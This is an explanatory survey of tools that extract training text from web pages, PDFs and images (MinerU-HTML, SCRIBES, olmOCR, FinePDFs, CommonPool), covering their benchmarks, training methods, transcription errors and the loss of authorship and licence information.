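The code and table scores depend heavily on formatting. Resiliparse returns plain text with no marks around code or table cells, so it scores close to zero on both even when it extracts all the words. On the same 545 pages, its plain-text score is higher than trafilatura's (73.8 to 68.9), according to OpenDataLab's *WebMainBench*. The table scores also don't predict how useful the text is for training. Resiliparse has the lowest table score, but Li and colleagues found that training on its text from pages with tables produced by far the best model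 at answering questions about tables.

MinerU-HTML leads trafilatura by 18 points on the team's own benchmark but by less than 2 on WCEB. One likely reason is that the same team set the rules for the benchmark and for the model's training labels. Both sets of rules treat usernames as clutter, for example, so a tool that keeps them loses points on the benchmark. Another likely reason is that the older collections are mostly news articles and blogs, which rule-based tools already handle well.

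An outside test, *WCXB* (Foley, 2026), suggests that both reasons play a part. It ran 13 extractors on 1,497 recent pages of seven types and scored each one's output by the words it shared with a reference text. MinerU-HTML scored 82.7, resiliparse 79.7 and trafilatura 79.1. MinerU-HTML and trafilatura were almost level on articles, at 92.8 and 92.4, but on forums MinerU-HTML scored 79.4 and trafilatura 57.5. MinerU-HTML did badly on product-grid pages, scoring 50.6, and trafilatura beat it on technical documentation.

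Foley's own tool came first with 85.9, but Foley had tuned it on the same pages. Another weakness is that a language model drafted the reference texts and only one person checked them. Still, MinerU-HTML's lead of about 3 points over the common rule-based tools is probably a better guide to mixed web pages than a lead of 18. Such scores vary greatly with the pages and the measure. ReaderLM-v2, for example, scored 74.1 in this test and 22.8 on WebMainBench.

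The small model comes close to much larger ones at the labelling task itself. Using more training examples than in the first paper, Liu and colleagues reached 87.8 on WebMainBench, and OpenDataLab's *MinerU-HTML* gives a score of 90.0 for version 1.1. When the team replaced the small model with DeepSeek-V3.2 and left the rest of the system unchanged, the score was 91.0. DeepSeek-V3.2 has 685 billion parameters, about a thousand times as many as the small model, which has learned to copy most of the larger model's decisions.

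### Training models on the extracted text

Ma and colleagues also tested whether better extraction leads to a better language model. They ran MinerU-HTML and trafilatura on the same two Common Crawl releases from 2023, then filtered and deduplicated both versions in the same way. This left 372 billion tokens from MinerU-HTML and 317 billion from trafilatura. They then trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters, each on 62 billion tokens from one version, and gave both 13 standard tests. The MinerU-HTML model averaged 50.82% and the trafilatura model 49.74%. Models trained on FineWeb and RefinedWeb scored 49.61% and 49.13%.

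The team built WebMainBench but not these 13 tests, so its definition of main content gives MinerU-HTML no advantage here. However, the paper reports only one training run for each version. Li and colleagues found that repeat runs of the same set-up can differ by about this much, though they used smaller models and other tests.

The scores from earlier in training show similar swings. Ma and colleagues tested both models at 15 checkpoints. The MinerU-HTML model was ahead at 14 of them, and its average lead over all 15 was 0.66 percentage points. Late in training, its score dropped from 50.43% to 49.61% between consecutive checkpoints, then rose to 50.64%. The extractor did not cause those changes of 0.8 and 1.0 percentage points. The lead at 14 checkpoints is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because they all come from the same pair of runs.

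The result is good evidence that MinerU-HTML's text is no worse for training than trafilatura's, and weaker evidence that it is slightly better. Measuring the difference would take several training runs on each extractor's text. None of the 13 tests covers writing code or reading tables, where the extractors' output differs most, so the experiment may have missed some of the benefit. The gain in the amount of text is more certain, as the same crawl yielded 17% more tokens after filtering.

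The team's other comparison is harder to interpret. They had a language model, DeepSeek-Chat-V3, choose the better extraction for each of 10,000 pages. It chose MinerU-HTML's version 72% of the time, after the results were weighted to match the whole corpus. But it usually chose the longer version, and MinerU-HTML's was longer on average. The extra text may well be real content, as Ma and colleagues conclude, or the model may be biased towards longer text.

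### Later extractors

Other teams have since trained small models for the same job. *news-crawler-LM* (2026) presents one for news sites. It was trained on the output of rule-based extractors and is meant to handle publishers that no one has written rules for.

*ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) combines labelling with generating. Its model also has 0.6 billion parameters. The model receives all the visible text of a page, including menus and footers, and first lists the numbers of the lines to remove. It then keeps what is left, makes further cuts, discards the page, or rewrites it. On 22 tests, a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on the resulting text scored 27.3, compared with 26.2 for the best alternative.

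ReScraper probably removes a licence line in the footer, as MinerU-HTML does, because Yu and colleagues used MinerU-HTML's model to train it which lines to cut. It could in principle keep the line, since it receives the footer, which MinerU-HTML deletes without processing. Because ReScraper also rewrites the text, it can't guarantee that none of its output is invented. If it rewrote Ruth Okell's ferry article, a search of the corpus for her sentences might find nothing, even though the model had trained on a version of her work.

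## SCRIBES: a language model that writes extraction scripts

MinerU-HTML turns a model's labels for one page into rules for every page with the same layout. In SCRIBES, which researchers at Stanford University and Meta presented in 2025, the language model writes the whole extraction script. The script returns separate facts from tables and lists instead of running text. Such scripts are much older than language models, and early ones often stopped working when a site changed its design.

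### Wrapper induction

In the 1990s, shopping and travel services needed data from other companies' websites, and programmers wrote a separate script for each site. *Wrapper Induction for Information Extraction* (Kushmerick, Weld and Doorenbos, 1997) called such a script a wrapper. Writing wrappers by hand was slow and error-prone, so the paper proposed wrapper induction, in which software learns the wrapper from pages with the data already marked.

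Their example is a page that lists countries in bold and dialling codes in italics. A wrapper could take whatever is in bold as a country and the next italic text as its code. But the page's heading and the word "End" at the bottom are also in bold, so the wrapper needs to know where the list starts and stops. Six strings are enough to describe it:

```
list starts after   <P>
list ends at        <HR>
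country             <B> ... </B>
code                <I> ... </I>
```

To learn these strings, the software looks for text that always comes just before or just after each kind of data on the marked pages. It tries combinations until one reproduces all the marks. In tests that included deliberately faulty marks, it needed about five pages on average for an email directory and 29 for a telephone directory. Kushmerick and colleagues also found that wrappers of this type could handle 48 of the 100 websites they surveyed.

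Such a wrapper depends on details that a web designer may change at any time. If the designer replaces the italics with another tag, the wrapper finds no codes. If the designer adds each country's population in italics before the code, the wrapper returns populations as dialling codes and reports no error.

Lerman, Minton and Knoblock (2011), in *Wrapper Maintenance*, measured how often this happened. They checked 27 wrappers every seven to ten days from May 1999 to March 2000 and found 37 changes. Seven came from edits to the wrappers and 30 from the websites, or roughly one website change per wrapper in ten months. Their software learned what each kind of data usually looked like, such as a phone number that begins with three digits in brackets, and raised an alarm when new data looked different. It caught 35 of the 37 changes but also raised 13 false alarms. One came from a stock-price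 page, because most shares had fallen on the day the software learned the pattern and risen on the day of the test.

Someone then had to fix the wrapper. *Design of Automatically Adaptable Web Wrappers* (2011) describes this as expensive work for specialists, and notes that small changes to pages are much more common than large ones.

### One script for many pages

SCRIBES replaces the specialist with a language model. In *Web-Scale Script-Based Scribes*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) give the model a single page and have it write a Python program that should work on every similar page of the site. The program must return each fact on the page as a triple, which consists of a subject, a predicate (the property or relation) and an object.

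For the invented *Skerry Post* page, the model might write this:

```python
from bs4 import BeautifulSoup

def main(html):
    page = BeautifulSoup(html, "html.parser")
    title = page.find("h1").get_text(strip=True)
    triples = []
    for row in page.select("article table tr"):
        cells = [c.get_text(strip=True) for c in row.find_all("td")]
        if len(cells) == 2:
            triples.append((title, cells[0], cells[1]))
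    return triples
```

The script finds the headline, goes through the table row by row, and returns two triples:

```
("Winter ferry times", "Weekdays", "07:40")
("Winter ferry times", "Sundays", "10:15")
```

The script above would work equally well on a page called "Summer ferry times" with ten rows. A script that searched for the word "Weekdays" would be correct on the winter page but might find nothing on the summer one. If the summer timetable had a third column for the last boat, though, the script above would skip every row, because it accepts only rows with two cells. The model has to predict from one page what will vary on the others.

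Raw pages also average about 114,000 tokens in the team's data, which is too long for many models. Before the model receives a page, software removes the scripts and styling. In a long run of similar elements, such as table rows, it keeps the first three and adds a comment with the number omitted. This shortens the average page to about 17,000 tokens.

### The reward

Good extraction scripts are hard to write even for experts, so the team had no large set of example scripts to train the model on. They used reinforcement learning instead. The model writes eight scripts for the same page, software runs and scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write scripts like the higher-scoring ones. People need to supply only the correct triples for each page, which is easier than writing scripts.

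To score a script on one page, the software pairs the extracted triples with the most similar correct ones, comparing them character by character. It then calculates an F1 score from 0 to 1. The reward is the mean of these scores over all n pages in the group, including the page from which the model wrote the script:

```
reward = (score on page 1 + score on page 2 + ... + score on page n) / n
```

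For example, in a group of 13 pages, a script that scores 0.9 on the one page the model received and 0.4 on each of the other 12 gets a reward of (0.9 + 12 × 0.4) / 13, or 0.44. A second script that scores 0.6 on that page and 0.55 on each of the others gets a reward of 0.55. Training therefore favours the second script, even though it does worse on the page the model received.

The paper also gives a second form of the equation, which multiplies the score on the script's own page by 1/n and the sum of the other scores by (n − 1)/n. This form must contain a mistake, because it would give the first script a reward of about 4.5, although no score can exceed 1. The two forms agree only if the second uses the average of the other scores instead of their sum.

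To test the reward, Liu, Sun and colleagues trained another copy of their smaller, 14-billion-parameter model and rewarded it only for how well each script worked on the page it was written for. Its F1 score on that page was 1.2 points higher (out of 100) than the first copy's, but on other pages it scored 9.5, compared with 16.7 for the first copy. Both copies were instructed to make their scripts reusable, but the instruction did not achieve much without a matching reward.

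### Training data

The correct triples came from a related Meta project, in which people had annotated pages from 139 popular websites. Liu, Sun and colleagues used the 56 sites with more than one annotated page, 34 for training (192 pages) and 22 for testing (76 pages). They dropped pages that were still too long for the model after shortening, which left 141 for training and 65 for testing. The results therefore leave out some of the hardest pages.

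The team added pages from Common Crawl to cover more layouts. They grouped pages whose addresses were identical up to the last part, and kept a group if it had at least 30 pages and a classifier found tables or similar content on at least 90% of them. This gave 1,898 usable groups from less than 1% of one crawl. Nobody had annotated these pages, so the team had GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI, extract triples directly from each page, and used those triples as the answers for scoring.

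Many of those answers were wrong, since the best model scored only about 40 out of 100 in the team's test of direct extraction on annotated pages. The team therefore trained first on the annotated pages, and then only on Common Crawl pages where the resulting model's scripts had returned no triples. On those pages, a script that extracts something is likely to be an improvement even if the answers used for training are poor. The same answers could train the model to make mistakes on pages where it already writes a good script.

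The evidence for using only the failures is mixed. The larger SCRIBES model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 28.1 after training on annotated pages alone, 29.7 after further training on all the Common Crawl groups, and 33.2 when the further training used only the failures. The smaller model scored about the same with all the groups (22.0) as with only the failures (21.8). The order of training mattered more for the smaller model, which scored 9.2 when trained on Common Crawl pages alone and 6.5 when trained on both kinds of page mixed together.

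### Results

The table shows F1 scores out of 100 on websites absent from the model's training data. For these scores, a second language model judged whether paired triples meant the same thing. "Own page" is the page from which the model wrote the script. Models without SCRIBES training could try up to three times if a script failed or returned nothing. In the last two rows, the model writes no script and extracts triples from the text of each page separately.

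| Method | Own page | Other pages | All pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, script with retries | 25.9 | 16.4 | 19.4 |
| GPT-4o, script with retries | 31.2 | 21.1 | 24.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, script with retries | 36.6 | 33.3 | 34.3 |
| SCRIBES 32B, annotated pages only | 30.3 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| SCRIBES 32B, with Common Crawl failures | 34.6 | 32.4 | 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, direct extraction | – | – | 29.9 |
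| GPT-OSS-120B, direct extraction | – | – | 40.4 |

Training raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 19.4 to 33.2 and nearly closed the gap between its scores on the page it wrote the script from and on the other pages. The trained model's scripts also did slightly better than the same model extracting from every page directly. But 33.2 is still a low score. The best scripts found about 37% of the facts, and only 36% of the triples they returned were correct. GPT-OSS-120B did about as well without SCRIBES training, and better when it processed every page directly.

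In one of the paper's examples, a script extracted triples from a US regulator's record of a filing by an investment fund. It scored 51.6, well above average, but missed the fund's business and mailing addresses and returned some triples with an empty object. It also used the filing's title as the subject of all the other facts. One triple, for example, assigns the ticker symbol EMCCX to the filing instead of to one class of the fund's shares, so it is wrong even though every word in it was on the page.

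The model did worst on pages with a lot of HTML for little text, and on pages without a regular table. Nested lists and headings that span several columns also lowered its scores.

### Cost

Running a finished script takes very little compute compared with running a language model. In a trial on 113,129 Common Crawl pages, SCRIBES extracted 2.79 million triples with only 4,661 calls to the model, or about one for every 24 pages. Nobody measured how many of those triples were correct.

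Writing a script requires a page's HTML, which averages 8,879 tokens after shortening, while direct extraction requires only the plain text, which averages 2,399. Writing a script therefore takes about 3.7 times as much computation as extracting from one page, but saves computation once a site has four similar pages. With 100 similar pages, the script needs about 1/27 of the computation that direct extraction would.

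Liu, Sun and colleagues estimate that for 100,000 groups of 100 pages, SCRIBES would save 1.12 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, even after counting those used in training. That is nearly three-quarters of the roughly 1.5 × 10²¹ operations that direct extraction with a model of the same size would take.

### Whether triples help a model answer questions

A language model can answer questions from a web page without any triples. *Knowledge Extraction on Semi-Structured Content* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the study that produced the annotated pages, tested whether triples make its answers more accurate. On pages without menus and adverts, GPT-4o already answered 96.3% of questions correctly, and the annotators' triples raised this only to 96.7%. On whole pages, they raised its accuracy from 86.3% to 90.5%, and that of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters from 75.9% to 83.8%.

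Extracted triples are much worse than the annotators', which are close to perfect. The best model in the study scored 77 for extraction on cleaned pages and 28 on whole pages. Triples from model-written scripts helped models with 3 billion parameters on cleaned pages, raising their scores by about five percentage points on unfamiliar sites, but slightly lowered the scores of models with 70 billion or more. Sun and colleagues had no success with scripts on whole pages.

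Cleaning pages before using them can also lower accuracy. When the team ran trafilatura on the whole pages first, the Llama model's accuracy on unfamiliar sites fell from 75.9% to 51.8% because the extractor had removed many of the answers.

SCRIBES got scripts to work on whole pages at least some of the time. On 416 questions about its test pages, GPT-4o answered 82.5% correctly from the page text and 86.6% when it also had the SCRIBES triples. With the annotators' triples, it answered 87.4% correctly. All five smaller models in the test also improved, by 0.5 to 3.1 points.

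Surprisingly, triples with so many errors helped almost as much as correct ones. GPT-4o scored only 82.7% with the more accurate triples from direct extraction. The gain from the SCRIBES triples is about 17 questions, so some of it may be luck. The test also favours triples, because a language model drafted the questions partly from the annotators' triples. Facts that no annotator had recorded were therefore less likely to be tested.

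### Later systems

*Co-Scraper* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher scores, with an F1 of about 95, using a smaller model of 8 billion parameters. The model works from three pages of a site. It first picks out the parts of each page that matter for the request, which cuts the average page from 19,700 tokens to 700, and then writes the script.

That score is not comparable with the 33.2 for SCRIBES. Co-Scraper extracts three to five named items, such as a book's title, author and price, while SCRIBES has to extract every fact on the page without being given a list of items. Even on its easier task, Co-Scraper got all the items right on only about 70% of pages.

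Neither test covers site redesigns. Scripts written by a language model still rely on tags and class names, so a redesign can break them, as redesigns broke the wrappers of the 1990s. In *LiveWeb-IE*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that systems of this kind scored on average over 15% lower on restructured versions of websites than on old snapshots of the same sites. On their test of live sites, the best system scored 48.6 and people scored 86.6.

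Repairs have at least become easier. *Social-Annotate* (2026) describes a browser extension for collecting social media posts that uses a language model to replace broken rules. The extension tests the new rules on a saved page and in a real browser, then shows the operator what has changed. Breakage is less of a concern for a developer working from Common Crawl because archived pages never change, though a script may still fail on the next month's crawl.

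### Provenance of scripts and triples

A saved script is an exact record of how someone extracted the data. Anyone who has the script and the archived page can run it again and get the same triples. They can also read the script to see which parts of the page it extracts. The ferry script extracts the headline and the table, but not Ruth Okell's byline or the licence in the footer. A developer could add a line to collect the licence, and that line would work on every page with the same layout.

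The triples themselves contain much less information. A SCRIBES script receives the page's HTML but not its address, and none of a triple's three parts is for a source. The triple about the 10:15 boat does not show that it came from the *Skerry Post*, who wrote the article, or that the times were for the winter of 2026. It may be false by the following summer, and a reader would have no date to check. Someone could trace the triples in the investment fund example because the page title happens to include the filing's number, but most page titles have no such number.

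Some extraction systems remove context on purpose. The instructions in *A Dynamic Self-Evolving Extraction System* (2026) require every triple to make sense without the surrounding text. This makes a fact easier to combine with facts from elsewhere, but also easier to pass on without its origin.

The loss is avoidable. Dong, Zhong and Miller (2025) built *ModelTables*, a collection of more than 90,000 tables about AI models, and linked each table to the model and publication it came from. A collection of triples could do much the same by adding a fourth field for the page's address.

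The SCRIBES team filtered its Common Crawl pages by language, layout and adult content, but describes no check for robots.txt or other consent signals. Yang and colleagues checked the robots.txt file and terms of use of all 15 websites in their test, then wrote to the administrators and waited for explicit permission. This process would hardly be practical for the thousands of sites that SCRIBES is meant to cover.

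### Facts and wording

Copyright protects the way an author expresses a fact, not the fact itself. Okell or her newspaper owns her sentences, but nobody owns the fact that a boat leaves at 07:40. A developer who takes only the timetable as triples is therefore in a stronger legal position than one who copies the article, but still faces some risk. Copyright can cover an original selection or arrangement of facts, and EU law gives the makers of some databases a separate right to stop others from extracting a substantial part.

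However, a triple can contain more than a bare fact. The SCRIBES team instructed the model that labeled Common Crawl pages to keep long passages of text whole, as the object of a triple. On the ferry page, this could produce a triple with "Winter ferry times" as the subject, "description" as the predicate, and two paragraphs of Okell's article as the object. That triple would contain her wording, and storing it in a table of facts wouldn't change who owns it.

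### Uses in training

Developers have trained models on data of this kind, though on a small scale. The SCRIBES model learned from triples that another model had extracted from Common Crawl. Sun and colleagues trained models both to extract triples and to answer questions. On whole pages, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters reached 72.6% accuracy when trained this way, compared with 66.5% when trained on questions alone. *TabuLM* (2026), a language model for tables in Kinyarwanda, used 172 tables from Rwandan government bodies in its main training. Its documentation lists all four groups of sources, which is easier to do for 172 tables than for billions of pages.

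Liu, Sun and colleagues propose using SCRIBES triples in a large training corpus as future work, arguing that most open corpora contain almost no tables or lists. C4, for example, dropped every line that did not end in a punctuation mark, which removed most table rows. The argument applies less to newer corpora such as AICC, whose extractor keeps tables. Li and colleagues also showed that models can learn from tables as ordinary text, without triples. Most triples from the present scripts would be wrong, so a developer would have to deal with the errors before using them.

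## olmOCR: reading documents from images of their pages

The extractors described so far all depend on HTML, whose tags show where a paragraph or a table begins. Most PDF files have no such tags, and a plain scan contains no text at all. olmOCR, which the Allen Institute for AI released in February 2025, works from a picture of each page. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, reads the picture and transcribes it. Developers can use olmOCR to turn reports, academic papers and old scans into training text. Because the model generates this text, it can include words that were never on the page.

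### Why PDFs are hard to extract

A PDF file stores instructions for drawing a page. Suppose the *Skerry Post* also publishes its printed page as a PDF, with the ferry article in the left column and the timetable in the right. In simplified form, part of the file might look like this:

```
 72 700 Td (The first boat now) Tj
320 700 Td (Weekdays 07:40) Tj
 72 688 Td (leaves at these times.) Tj
```

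Each line gives a position, measured from the bottom left corner of the page, and the characters to draw there. A program that takes the text in file order gets "The first boat now Weekdays 07:40 leaves at these times." Better programs estimate where the columns are from the gaps between pieces of text, but they are less reliable on complex layouts. Formulas are harder still, because an exponent is only a small character drawn slightly above the line.

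A scan is a photograph of the page, so the file may have no characters to extract. Optical character recognition (OCR) software has converted such images into text for decades. Older programs such as Tesseract first find the blocks of text and then recognise the characters, so a mistake in the first stage carries over into the second.

### How olmOCR transcribes a page

*olmOCR 2* (Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo, 2025) describes the current version, which has 7 billion parameters. The software renders each page as an image 1,288 pixels along its longer side, and the model works from that image alone. The first release used 1,024 pixels and also gave the model some of the text embedded in the PDF, with its position on the page.

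The model then writes out the page in natural reading order, with tables in HTML, formulas in LaTeX (a notation for typesetting mathematics) and short descriptions of pictures. It puts a few lines of metadata above the text, such as the language and whether the page needs rotating, but these don't include the author or licence.

Sometimes the model gets stuck repeating a phrase and never finishes. The software then tries again at a higher temperature, which makes the model choose less likely tokens more often. The temperature starts at 0.1 and rises in steps of 0.1 to a maximum of 0.8. Because the model chooses tokens with some randomness, two runs on the same page may give slightly different transcriptions, unlike two runs of a SCRIBES script.

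olmOCR costs under $200 per million pages, according to the toolkit's home page, Allen Institute for AI's *olmocr*. The institute used olmOCR on the academic PDFs its crawler collected for Olmo 3.

### Training with pass-or-fail tests

Poznanski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose vision-language model, to imitate transcriptions that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had made of 267,962 pages from over 100,000 PDFs. Like the SCRIBES team, they then used reinforcement learning, in this case with a reward for passing automatic tests.

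Writing such tests by hand takes hours, because someone has to establish exactly what is on each page. The team instead had Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, write HTML pages that closely resembled real PDF pages. Software turned each HTML page into an image for olmOCR to transcribe and generated the tests from the same HTML. If Claude misread a word in the original PDF, the image and the tests still matched. This cost about 12 cents per page and produced 30,381 tests for 2,186 pages.

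For the *Skerry Post* PDF, four of the tests might be:

```
present  "The first boat now leaves"
order    "The first boat now leaves" comes before "Weekdays"
table    "07:40" is to the right of "Weekdays"
absent   "© 2026 Skerry Post"
```

The model writes 28 transcriptions of each page, and the reward for each is mainly the share of tests it passes. A transcription that gets the article and timetable right but keeps the copyright line would pass three of these four tests and score 0.75. Without the line, it would score 1. For the last test, the software checks that the transcription omits the text Claude marked as a header or footer in its HTML. olmOCR 2 has learned to leave footers out because training rewarded it for that, whereas MinerU-HTML deletes them by a fixed rule.

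Poznanski and colleagues preferred these tests to counting the characters that differ from a reference text. A caption in the middle of an article could reasonably go before or after a paragraph, for example, and a character count would penalise one of those placements. But each page has only about 14 tests, so most words are untested, and the model could change one of them without losing reward.

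### Benchmark scores

The team's benchmark, olmOCR-Bench, applies the same kinds of tests to real pages. The table shows the percentage of tests passed by the first release, an improved version before reinforcement learning, and olmOCR 2.

| Type of page or test | First release | Before reinforcement learning | olmOCR 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics papers | 63.3 | 78.6 | 83.0 |
| Tables | 62.3 | 72.9 | 84.9 |
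| Several columns | 67.6 | 77.3 | 83.7 |
| Headers and footers left out | 93.4 | 95.1 | 96.1 |
| Old scans | 38.6 | 43.9 | 47.7 |
| Overall | 68.2 | 78.5 | 82.4 |

Over two-thirds of the overall gain came before reinforcement learning. Starting at a lower temperature added 4.6 points, and fixing a bug in the order of the image and the instructions added another 3.0. Reinforcement learning helped most with tables. However, the last step also included new training pages and averaging the weights of six models, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed.

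Newer systems have since overtaken olmOCR 2 on its own benchmark. In January 2026, LightOn reported that its model, with only 1 billion parameters, had beaten the previous leader, Chandra, by more than 1.5 points. Chandra's maker had reported a score of 83.1. CodeSOTA's *Chandra OCR 2* (2026) lists 85.9 for Chandra's successor, and IDP Leaderboard's *OlmOCR Bench* lists 87.4 for Nanonets OCR-3. These last two figures need some caution, because CodeSOTA is a site that collects scores and Nanonets appears to run IDP Leaderboard. Even Nanonets OCR-3 passes only 49.6% of the tests on old scans.

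The gap is wider on an outside test. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) averages scores over clean, degraded and real-world pages. olmOCR 2 scored 47.8, while Logics-Parsing-v2, a model from February 2026, scored 67.4. olmOCR 2 did better than the August 2025 version of olmOCR on degraded and real-world pages, but scored almost the same on clean ones (56.5 and 56.4), so its training on tests like those in olmOCR-Bench may have helped less on other tests.

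### Corrected spelling

A model trained on ordinary prose learns which words are likely to come next, and it may write a likely word even when the page has a different one. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) measured this on 15 systems in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*. They made 500 English pages in clear type, then scrambled the inner letters of about 7% of the words, so that "standard" became "sdanartd". A faithful transcription would keep the scrambled spelling.

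The table shows the percentage of words that four of the systems got wrong. The last column shows how many of the errors on scrambled words came from restoring the normal spelling.

| System | All words, clean pages | Scrambled words | Other words on the scrambled pages | Errors that restored the spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR 2 | 0.42 | 4.81 | 3.76 | 58.6% |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | 0.37 | 1.15 | 0.93 | 16.2% |
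| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0% |
| Tesseract | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0% |

olmOCR 2 copied over 95% of the scrambled words correctly. In their text, Lee and colleagues describe the 58.6% as a share of all scrambled words, which cannot be right if the model made errors on fewer than 5% of them. It restored the normal spelling of roughly 3% of the scrambled words.

More surprisingly, misspelled words can also make olmOCR 2 less reliable on the rest of the page. An average page had about 600 words, 44 of them scrambled. At these rates, olmOCR 2 would get about two of the scrambled words and 21 of the unchanged words wrong, compared with two or three errors on a clean page.

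Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model from Google, did about as well as Tesseract, so a model can generate text without rewriting it. However, it failed to process at least one version of 44 of the 500 pages. The scrambling was also artificial, and real typing errors or stains may affect the models differently.

Short words seem to be most at risk of being wrongly corrected. In a separate test, the model Qwen3-VL-4B restored the original spelling of about 8–10% of scrambled words with four to six letters and none with eight or more. A short surname that looks like a misspelling of a common word might be changed in the same way, though the test did not cover names.

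### Changed names and invented passages

Similar errors occur with real documents. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 systems on 175 pages from the archive of Uruguay's military dictatorship. Most were vision-language models, but olmOCR was not among them. The best system, Qwen 3.6, got 1.7% of characters wrong on the median page, compared with 11.9% for Tesseract. But Qwen's mean error rate was 11.2%, because it failed badly on a few pages.

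The models had instructions to keep the original spelling and not to invent missing text. Several corrected the spelling anyway, but inconsistently. Qwen 3.6 corrected "avejas" but left "permamentes" as the typist had written it. Some models added passages or replaced names and dates with others that fitted the sentence. Gardella and colleagues do not give a rate for these errors, which barely affect the usual error rates because a wrong surname may differ from the right one by only a few characters. In an archive that people use to investigate human rights abuses, a wrong surname could identify the wrong person.

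The first olmOCR model made up text most clearly when given blank pages, because a bug had removed all of them from its training data. Poznanski and colleagues fixed the bug and retrained the model, but its benchmark score stayed at 78.5, so the benchmark had not been measuring this failure.

All these errors weaken the claim that an item in a corpus is a copy of its source. Unlike MinerU-HTML's output, a transcription can contain words that are not in its source, and nothing in the text marks them. A search for an author's exact sentence may fail because the model corrected a misspelling, just as it may fail on ReScraper's pages because they were rewritten. A checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, would show only that the transcription had not changed since the model wrote it. Someone has to compare the transcription with the original page to establish that it is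 a true copy.

### FinePDFs

The largest public corpus made only from PDFs is FinePDFs, which the AI company Hugging Face released in September 2025. It contains 475 million documents and about 3 trillion tokens. The documents come from Common Crawl releases between 2013 and February 2025, in which PDFs are about 0.6% of the files. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) explains how the team made the corpus.

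Common Crawl's size limit left 25.6% of PDFs incomplete in one 2023 crawl, compared with about 2% of HTML pages. The team tried to download 303 million truncated files again from their original addresses, but many of the older links were dead, and it got 137 million usable PDFs. After adding the files that Common Crawl had stored in full and removing exact copies and corrupted files, the team had 1.29 billion PDFs.

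Transcribing all of these PDFs from images would have cost too much, so the team trained a small classifier to predict which ones had usable embedded text. They sent about 919 million documents to Docling, which extracts that text and uses a small model to work out the layout. The other 369 million, including all the truncated ones, went to RolmOCR, a vision-language model that the company Reducto had trained on olmOCR's data. Filtering and deduplication then removed most of the documents.

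RolmOCR also invented text on pages that were blank or mostly pictures. For one page with decorative handwriting, it wrote three paragraphs about a "network of connections" and the complexity of modern society. This happened on about 0.1% of pages, which is probably at least 300,000 pages in a corpus of this size. The team noticed that the invented passages all began with "The", so they had another model check pages that started this way and removed the bad ones. This check would have missed any invented text that began differently, and Hugging Face warns on the dataset's page that such errors may remain.

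The corpus is still useful for training. Models trained on FinePDFs alone did about as well as those trained on a leading mixture of web text, and combining the two did better than either. Hugging Face recommends keeping PDFs below a quarter of the total.

### Title pages, footers and source records

An author's name usually survives if it is part of the main text on a title page. One sample record in FinePDFs is a US design patent whose text includes the applicant and the inventors. Another is a manual for cinema equipment that still has its opening disclaimer. To protect privacy, the team replaced email addresses with placeholders, including those that academics print under their names.

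Notices in headers and footers are much less likely to survive. To remove repeated headers, watermarks and company names, the team compared the top and bottom lines of each document's pages, ignoring differences in page numbers, and deleted the longest pattern that appeared on enough pages. A licence that appears once, inside the front matter, should survive this step, but the software will probably delete one printed at the foot of every page. olmOCR 2 might drop even a notice that appears only once if it looks like a footer, such as the licence line at the bottom of a journal article's first page.

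FinePDFs records much more about processing than most corpora do, though it has no field for an author or a licence. Each record has the document's address, the crawl date, the name of the extractor, the positions where pages end, and the location of the file in Common Crawl's archive. A developer can often use these to find the original PDF and compare it with the extracted text.

However, the address often does not identify the publisher, because many of the most common addresses belong to file hosts such as Amazon's S3 and Google Cloud Storage. For instance, the patent in the sample has a Google storage address.

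The records are also less reliable for the files the team downloaded again. The crawl date is the date of Common Crawl's visit, and the archive holds only the truncated version. If a publisher had replaced the file in the meantime, the text would come from a document newer than the crawl date. Hugging Face points out that Common Crawl obeyed robots.txt when it crawled, but describes no new check of robots.txt before the second download.

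Some records in the first release listed the wrong extractor. An update in November 2025, two months later, corrected mix-ups between Docling and RolmOCR and fixed the archive locations. Anyone still using the first version may mistake a model's transcription for the PDF's embedded text.

### Screenshots

The olmOCR toolkit also accepts PNG and JPEG images, so a developer could give it a screenshot of a web page. The model has some relevant training, since its reinforcement learning used images of HTML pages, although these imitated printed documents. A screenshot would help with pages whose layout makes sense only on a screen, but it would omit anything in the HTML that a browser does not display, including the address of the ferry page's licence link and the alt text of Dai Prosser's photograph.

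## CommonPool: 12.8 billion image links and captions taken from web pages

Most large image datasets pair pictures with the alt text that describes them, which a screenshot leaves out. Models learn from billions of these pairs to match images with descriptions, or to generate an image from a written request. CommonPool, which a group of universities, companies and nonprofits released in April 2023, was then the largest public collection, with 12.8 billion pairs. Each record gives the address of an image file, the caption and some measurements, but not the image itself or the address of the page where it appeared.

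### How the pairs are made

Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues built CommonPool for a contest in which entrants try to choose the subset that trains the best model (*DataComp*, 2023). They started with Common Crawl's WAT files, which list the links on each archived page, for every crawl from 2014 to November 2022. They searched these files for image elements with alt text and copied each image's address and alt text. After removing repeated pairs and shuffling the rest, they used a program called img2dataset to request the images from the servers that hosted them.

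| Stage | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Different pairs of address and caption | 88 billion |
| Download attempted | 40 billion |
| Download successful | 16.8 billion |
| After removing explicit images and offensive captions | 13.6 billion |
| After removing images that resemble test questions | 13.1 billion |
| Random selection for release | 12.8 billion |

For each pair, the team released the image address, the caption, the picture's original size, a checksum, the positions of any faces, and scores from CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image. The index has no field for an author or a licence. The team licensed it under CC BY 4.0, which covers the links and captions but not the pictures.

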